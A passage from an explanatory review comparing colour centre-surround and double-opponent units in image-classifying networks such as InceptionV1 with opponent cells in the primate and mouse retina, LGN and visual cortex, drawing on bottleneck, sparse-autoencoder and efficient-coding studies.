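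Many units in AlexNet's first layer and in the fourth layer of both VGG networks were double-opponent. In the first VGG layers, most colour units preferred a single hue across their whole receptive field. Flachot attributes the difference to receptive field size, with double opponency appearing when the field is about ten pixels wide. If so, comparing networks at equal depth may be the wrong way to look for colour centre-surround units, because networks reach that width at different layers.

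Flachot's results, from three networks and images with real colour contrast, are good evidence that spatial colour comparison recurs. But Flachot uses "double-opponent" for both a red spot on cyan and red beside cyan, without separating the two layouts. InceptionV1 has colour contrast units in its first layer and centre-surround units only from conv2d2 onwards, so AlexNet's first-layer units may well be counterparts of the contrast units. It therefore remains open whether centre-surround units also recur.

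### Centre-surround filters that don't compare colours

In *Neural Echos* (2024), Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues found concentric patterns in several newer networks, including MobileNetV3, EfficientNet, ConvNeXt and ConvMixer. These networks use depthwise convolutions, which apply a separate filter to each channel instead of combining the channels. Many of the trained filters had larger weights at the centre than around it, or the reverse.

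Babaiee and colleagues rescaled each filter so that its weights ran from 0 to 1, then sorted the filters with k-means, an algorithm that groups similar items. They set the number of groups to three, expecting two centre-surround types and a remainder. In two of the groups, the average filter did have a clear centre-surround pattern. However, the rescaling removes the difference between a weakly excitatory surround and an inhibitory one. A filter with weights of 1 in the centre and 0.5 around it looks the same afterwards as one with 1 and −1, although only the second has an inhibitory surround.

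Even a filter with a truly inhibitory surround need not compare colours. Suppose it acts on a channel that carries the amount of red light and computes Rc − Rs. Its responses differ from those of the toy double-opponent unit, (Rc − Gc) − (Rs − Gs):

| Stimulus | Filter on the red channel | Double-opponent unit |
|---|---|---|
| Red spot on green | 1 | 2 |
| Red spot on black | 1 | 1 |
| White spot on black | 1 | 0 |
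| Uniform red | 0 | 0 |

The red-channel filter responds equally to a red spot on green and a white spot on black. To compare colours, the network must subtract the output of a matching filter on the green channel, which a later 1×1 convolution could do. Alternatively, the filter's input channel might already carry red minus green, and a single centre-surround filter would then produce a double-opponent unit. Distinguishing these cases requires knowing what each channel represents, but Babaiee and colleagues analyse only the shapes of the filters.

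They saw no comparable patterns in the ordinary convolutions of VGG16, ResNet50 and DenseNet201. This is weak evidence against colour centre-surround units in those networks, because InceptionV1's centre-surround units get their concentric layout by combining several contrast units. Someone who looked at the weights one input channel at a time would miss it.

### Are single units the right things to match?

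All these comparisons could miss a feature that one network represents with a single unit and another with several. Sparse autoencoders can avoid this problem because each feature they extract can combine many units.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, used an autoencoder to split unit 44 of conv2d1 into features for brightness gradients at several orientations, colour contrast and complex Gabor patterns. Olah and colleagues had been unable to categorise this unit, and a search for single colour contrast units would have missed it. Gorton also found curve detectors that filled gaps between the orientations covered by known units. If the colour family is missing some hues, the same method might find them.

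Gorton presents these results as examples from a very early report and does not examine colour centre-surround units. In the later layers, the autoencoders covered only the 3×3 branch of mixed3a and the 5×5 branch of mixed3b, so they left out the mixed3a branch that holds all the black-and-white versus colour units. Gorton had expected each feature to stay within one branch, but later experiments showed that many spread across several.

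Bozoukov (2025, *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*) trained sparse autoencoders on whole layers instead, from mixed4a to mixed4e. In mixed4d, units in a 1×1 branch contributed a large part of the colour features. This extends the finding that colour features cluster in particular branches, but these layers come mostly after the ones where the colour centre-surround family is best documented. Both studies also cover only InceptionV1. Testing universality would require training autoencoders on several networks and comparing the colour features they find.

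Vision transformers would be a more demanding test because they split an image into patches and use learned attention to exchange information between them, instead of relying on small sliding windows. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have looked for colour centre-surround features in vision transformers.

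## How closely the units match cells in the retina, LGN and visual cortex

*An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* compares the network's complex Gabor units to the complex cells of neuroscience, which respond to an edge even if its position shifts slightly. Its main text makes no such comparison for the colour centre-surround units. Their name implies a likeness, but physiologists use "centre-surround" for cells in the retina, the LGN and the cortex that respond to colour in quite different ways.

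### Single-opponent or double-opponent?

Colour-opponent cells in the primate retina and LGN are mostly single-opponent, like Wiesel and Hubel's red-centre cell. The InceptionV1 units are probably more like the double-opponent cells of V1, because they take input from colour contrast units. Measuring the units' responses to uniform colour would settle this, but no one appears to have published such measurements.

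Researchers disagree about how many of V1's double-opponent cells are concentric. Harris and colleagues cite Livingstone and Hubel (1984), who described double-opponent cells with no preferred orientation in patches of V1 called blobs. These cells match the units most closely in shape. In later recordings, oriented cells were more prominent. Such a cell might prefer red on one side and green on the other.

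The review *The physiology and psychophysics of the color-form relationship* describes a study that tested V1 neurons with patterns that varied only in colour or only in brightness. Many neurons responded almost equally to both. Most of these "colour-luminance" cells were equally selective for orientation with both kinds of pattern. The same group later renamed them double-opponent and estimated that they make up 30 per cent of V1 neurons. A minority of neurons responded only to colour, but they preferred coarse patterns and had no preferred orientation, so they seem more like single-opponent cells than like cells that detect a red spot on green.

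The 30 per cent figure is for cells that respond well to brightness patterns. The 5 to 10 per cent given earlier is for concentric double-opponent cells, which respond poorly to white light in any form, so the two figures do not directly contradict each other. Both layouts can meet the definition that Harris and colleagues take from Shapley and Hawken (2011), which depends on how a cell responds to colour patterns and uniform colour, not on the shape of its field.

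If most double-opponent cells in V1 are oriented, they resemble InceptionV1's colour contrast units more than its centre-surround units, which would have a less common counterpart in V1. The centre-surround units' responses to a white spot on black would help to show how close the match is, but no one appears to have published them.

Franke, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Asymmetric distribution of color-opponent response types across mouse visual cortex*, recorded 3,331 V1 neurons in three awake mice. A central spot and the area around it flickered independently in ultraviolet and green, which mouse cones can tell apart. About a third of the neurons responded most to opposite changes in the two colours, such as more green and less ultraviolet. Colour contrast accounted for 33 per cent of the variation in the neurons' preferred stimuli in the centre, but only 18 per cent in the surround,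 where brightness mattered more. Many of these cells therefore compare colours in the centre without making the reverse comparison in the surround, so they are not double-opponent in the strict sense.

### The order is different

In InceptionV1, edge detectors and colour contrast units appear in the first layer, but colour centre-surround units appear only in the third. In primates, centre-surround cells come first, in the retina and LGN, followed by V1, where most cells prefer a particular orientation. Harris and colleagues note that convolutional networks typically lack this progression.

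This is strong evidence against treating the colour centre-surround units as the network's version of retinal cells. It matters less in a comparison with V1, where oriented cells and concentric double-opponent cells occur in the same area. But InceptionV1 builds its centre-surround units from contrast units, which already compare colours between places, while V1 starts from LGN cells, most of which do not.

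The toy formulas show why this takes some work. Subtracting a green-centre type I cell from a red-centre one at the same place, and ignoring the clipping at zero, gives

(Rc − Gs) − (Gc − Rs) = (Rc + Rs) − (Gc + Gs).

The result compares red with green over the whole field, but not the centre with the surround. To compare centre with surround, V1 has to subtract the red-green difference at one place from the red-green difference at another.

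Something like the first step may happen in mice. Franke and colleagues compared their V1 data with existing recordings from retinal ganglion cells, in which colour contrast accounted for only 12 per cent of the variation in the centre. V1 receptive fields have larger centres, and they suggest that circuits after the retina combine retinal centres and surrounds to produce the stronger colour opponency in V1. The journal's editors called the data solid but the evidence for some of the conclusions incomplete.

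### Cone signals and RGB values

According to Harris and colleagues, Derrington, Krauskopf and Lennie (1984) found that the colour axes of macaque LGN cells follow cone signals rather than pure red, green, blue and yellow. One axis compares L cones with M cones, and the other compares S cones with L and M cones together. InceptionV1 receives red, green and blue pixel values rather than cone signals, and its centre-surround units cover many hues.

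Harris and colleagues used smaller networks to examine how much the input format matters. Before training, the hues that most excited or inhibited the units clustered at the extremes of the RGB system, where each channel is either fully on or fully off. Training increased the share of units that preferred green or magenta. Magenta light is red plus blue, so a green-magenta unit compares one input channel with the other two.

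The researchers then rotated the hues of the training images by 90 degrees. The most common preferred hues moved to the nearest RGB extremes, rather than rotating by 90 degrees as they should have if the images alone determined them. A smaller group that had preferred orange-red shifted by exactly 90 degrees, to green. The input format therefore largely determined the main axes, while the images determined some of the more specific preferences. The same may be true of InceptionV1's green-purple units, although the experiment did not include that network.

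An earlier version of this work claimed a closer likeness to biology. In *Spatial and Colour Opponency in Anatomically Constrained Deep Networks* (2019), Harris, Mihai and Hare called the most common opponency "decidedly red-green" and a good match for biological vision. In a workshop version of the same paper, Harris and colleagues also measured how much the networks' activity changed from one wavelength to the next, and found a curve much like the one for human hue discrimination. By 2020, they described the main axis as green-magenta and said it was unclear whether a hidden layer's activity should match human data. The later reading is safer because it rests on more controls and separates the effects of the images from those of the input format.

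### Falling below the baseline

Many neurons fire even without a stimulus, so inhibition can lower their firing rate below that baseline. A ReLU unit whose baseline is zero can't go lower, so its output is the same whether the inhibition is weak or strong.

This difference is one of degree, because a neuron can't fire at a negative rate either. Many macaque V1 neurons fire steadily while the animal looks at a grey screen, and particular patterns suppress them. Others are almost silent at rest, so their firing can drop very little. Likewise, a network unit with a positive constant can drop somewhat below its baseline. If the constant is 0.5, a total inhibitory input of −0.3 lowers the output to 0.2, but inputs of −1 and −2 both lower it to zero.

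A single unit's output may not show how strongly a stimulus inhibits it, but a pair of opposite units can preserve this information. When a purple spot on green silences the green-centre unit, it excites the purple-centre unit. InceptionV1 can thus represent both directions of a colour difference. The LGN's opponent cells also come in opposite types.

In 2020, Harris and colleagues reported that many units in their trained convolutional networks respond both above and below a baseline. They knew of no earlier demonstration of this in such a network. It is unknown whether InceptionV1's colour centre-surround units respond this way.

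### Why biology puts centre-surround cells first

The optic nerve, which carries the retina's signals, has far fewer fibres than the cortex has neurons. This bottleneck may explain the biological order. *A Unified Theory of Early Visual Representations from Retina to Cortex* (Lindsey, Ocko and colleagues, 2019) tested whether such a bottleneck could produce centre-surround cells.

The researchers trained networks to sort small greyscale photographs from the standard CIFAR-10 collection into ten classes. Each network had a two-layer "retina" followed by a "visual cortex" of up to four convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. The first retinal layer and each convolutional layer of the cortex had 32 channels. They varied the number of channels in the second retinal layer and trained each design ten times from different random weights.

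Most units at the retinal output had oriented receptive fields when that layer had 32 channels. Centre-surround fields appeared there when it had only four, two or one channels, and oriented fields appeared in the next layer, as in the retina and V1. The main exception was the design with no convolutional layers in the cortex, whose retinal fields varied from run to run and were hard to interpret.

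To measure orientation preference, Lindsey and colleagues divided a unit's strongest response to a bar at its preferred angle by its strongest response to a bar at right angles to it. A perfectly round field would score 1. The averages for networks with a one-channel bottleneck were:

| Receptive fields | Average ratio |
|---|---|
| Retinal output | 1.56 |
| First cortical layer | 3.05 |
| Second cortical layer | 2.57 |
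| Random noise, for comparison | 1.97 |

The retinal fields were rounder than random noise, whose chance irregularities give it some orientation preference. The evidence that they had opposing surrounds comes from looking at maps of the receptive fields. The ratio can't show this, since a plain round blob would also score 1.

Removing channels from a convolutional layer reduces both the variety of detectors and the number of neurons, so Lindsey and colleagues also tested which reduction was responsible for the centre-surround fields. They trained a version of the network in which neurons at different positions could learn different weights. Centre-surround fields still appeared, and the neurons fell into two groups, one excited by light in the centre and the other by darkness there. This suggests that the limit on the number of neurons is responsible.

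The basic result held after two further changes. Adding a second narrow layer to represent the LGN gave centre-surround fields in both narrow layers and oriented fields after them. Adding local normalisation, which scales each response by the activity around it, lowered accuracy slightly, but centre-surround fields still came before oriented ones. Local normalisation is a simple form of the suppression by surrounding activity found in real visual systems.

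These experiments help to explain why InceptionV1 has a different order, with edge detectors before centre-surround units. Lindsey and colleagues' networks without a tight early bottleneck had oriented fields where the others had centre-surround ones. InceptionV1 also lacks a tight early bottleneck, since its first layer expands three input channels to 64 and its second layer also has 64. But a bottleneck can't explain why InceptionV1 later develops colour centre-surround units, because these first appear in conv2d2, before the narrow layers inside the mixed blocks. The experiments also used greyscale images, so they didn't test colour.

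### The same experiment in colour

Harris and colleagues repeated the experiment with colour images. They used bottlenecks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 channels and between zero and four convolutional layers after the retina. With ten runs of each combination, one training condition required 300 networks. Their 2020 study had nine conditions but used 2,490 networks rather than 2,700, because they ran each combination only three times on ImageNet.

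In the main condition, nearly all units in a one-channel bottleneck were colour-opponent, and most were also spatially opponent. Both kinds of opponency were less common in the next layer, then more common again in the layer after. Harris and colleagues acknowledge that the drop in colour opponency doesn't match V1, where orientation-selective cells are often colour-opponent.

The other conditions tested what the result depends on:

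| Change to the training | Result |
|---|---|
| Greyscale images | Spatial opponency had a similar distribution across layers |
| CIELAB, a colour system with opponent axes | Almost the same as with RGB |
| Hues rotated by 90 degrees | Preferred hues changed, as described above |
| Colour channels randomly shuffled | Most colour opponency disappeared, but spatial opponency remained |
| Images cut into squares and rearranged | Both kinds fell somewhat at the retinal output |
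| Photographs of house numbers | Spatial opponency was common, but colour opponency was much weaker |
| ImageNet photographs | Opponency rose only with tight bottlenecks, and accuracy was just 5 to 20 per cent |
| Photographs of six kinds of scene | Opponency was common, but the layers differed clearly only with a one-channel bottleneck |

Untrained networks never showed either kind of opponency. This may be partly a result of the method, because if the constants in an untrained network are zero, every unit's response to black is zero and the ReLU prevents any image from lowering it. A more informative control used random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. Some units were opponent, but they were not organised across layers as they were in the trained network, so that organisation seems to come from training.

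These results are weaker evidence for colour centre-surround units than they appear, because Harris and colleagues' test for double opponency can count single-opponent units as double-opponent and miss double-opponent ones. It also doesn't distinguish a surround that encircles the centre from one that lies only on two sides of it.

In the one example that Harris and colleagues describe in detail, a network with a four-channel bottleneck, three of the four receptive field maps looked like greyscale edge filters, yet all three units passed the tests for double opponency. The fourth map looked like a red-blue or magenta-cyan centre-surround field, but its unit failed both tests because every test image raised its response above the baseline. Harris and colleagues warn that the maps are noisy, but the example still gives little reason to assume that a bottleneck produces concentric colour units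 just because it produces concentric greyscale ones.

In the 2019 version, the pattern of opponency moved one layer deeper each time the researchers added a layer after the retina, so it seemed to depend more on the distance from the output than from the input. But a biological account based on the optic nerve would predict that the pattern stays at the bottleneck.

### Does efficient coding explain the likeness?

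An older explanation for both centre-surround and opponent cells is efficient coding, the idea that the visual system preserves as much information as it can under a limit such as energy use or the number of connections. Natural images are highly redundant, because neighbouring points tend to have similar colours and a surface that reflects a lot of red light often reflects a lot of green too.

Opponent signals reduce this redundancy. Suppose red and green signals each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Their sum has a variance of 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 3.8, and their difference has a variance of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.2. The sum and difference are uncorrelated, so the visual system can send them separately without repeating information, and can give the smaller difference signal fewer resources. Signals from neighbouring positions are also correlated, so the same reasoning favours comparing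 a centre with its surround.

Efficient coding therefore predicts colour opponency and some form of spatial comparison, but not always a centre-surround arrangement. Wang and co-workers (2015), as described by Harris and colleagues, trained an efficient-coding model on natural images and obtained oriented edges with dark-light, yellow-blue and red-green contrasts. These edges resemble InceptionV1's contrast units more than its centre-surround units. Karklin and Simoncelli (2011) obtained centre-surround fields when they added noise to the images and a penalty on firing, but edge detectors without the noise. Lindsey and colleagues tried a similar combination in their networks without a bottleneck, and the fields remained oriented.

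Efficient coding theory does not easily explain why the retina and V1 differ, unless each faces a different limit. Lindsey and colleagues' bottleneck offers a single explanation for both. They also found that when their networks had more cortical layers, the retinal output was more linear and preserved more of the image, as efficient coding would suggest. With fewer layers, the retinal output discarded more of the image but made the object classes easier to separate.

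InceptionV1 is further from the theory's assumptions, because it is trained to label images correctly rather than to preserve information. The redundancy argument also gives at most three uncorrelated axes for three colour channels, so it doesn't explain why the network has centre-surround units for so many hues.

The shuffled-channel experiment is a more direct test. Shuffling red, green and blue leaves the three channels highly correlated, so opponent signals would still reduce redundancy. But it removes the link between particular colours and particular classes, and most colour opponency disappeared. Harris and colleagues suggest that colour opponency arises because networks need to identify colours consistently. The house-number results fit this explanation, since colour is little help in reading digits.

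Object recognition could also favour double opponency in particular. Patterson and colleagues point out that hue usually changes abruptly at the edges of objects, while illumination changes slowly across a scene. Besides keeping colours stable, comparing neighbouring colours would therefore pick out those edges, which could help both an animal and an image classifier.
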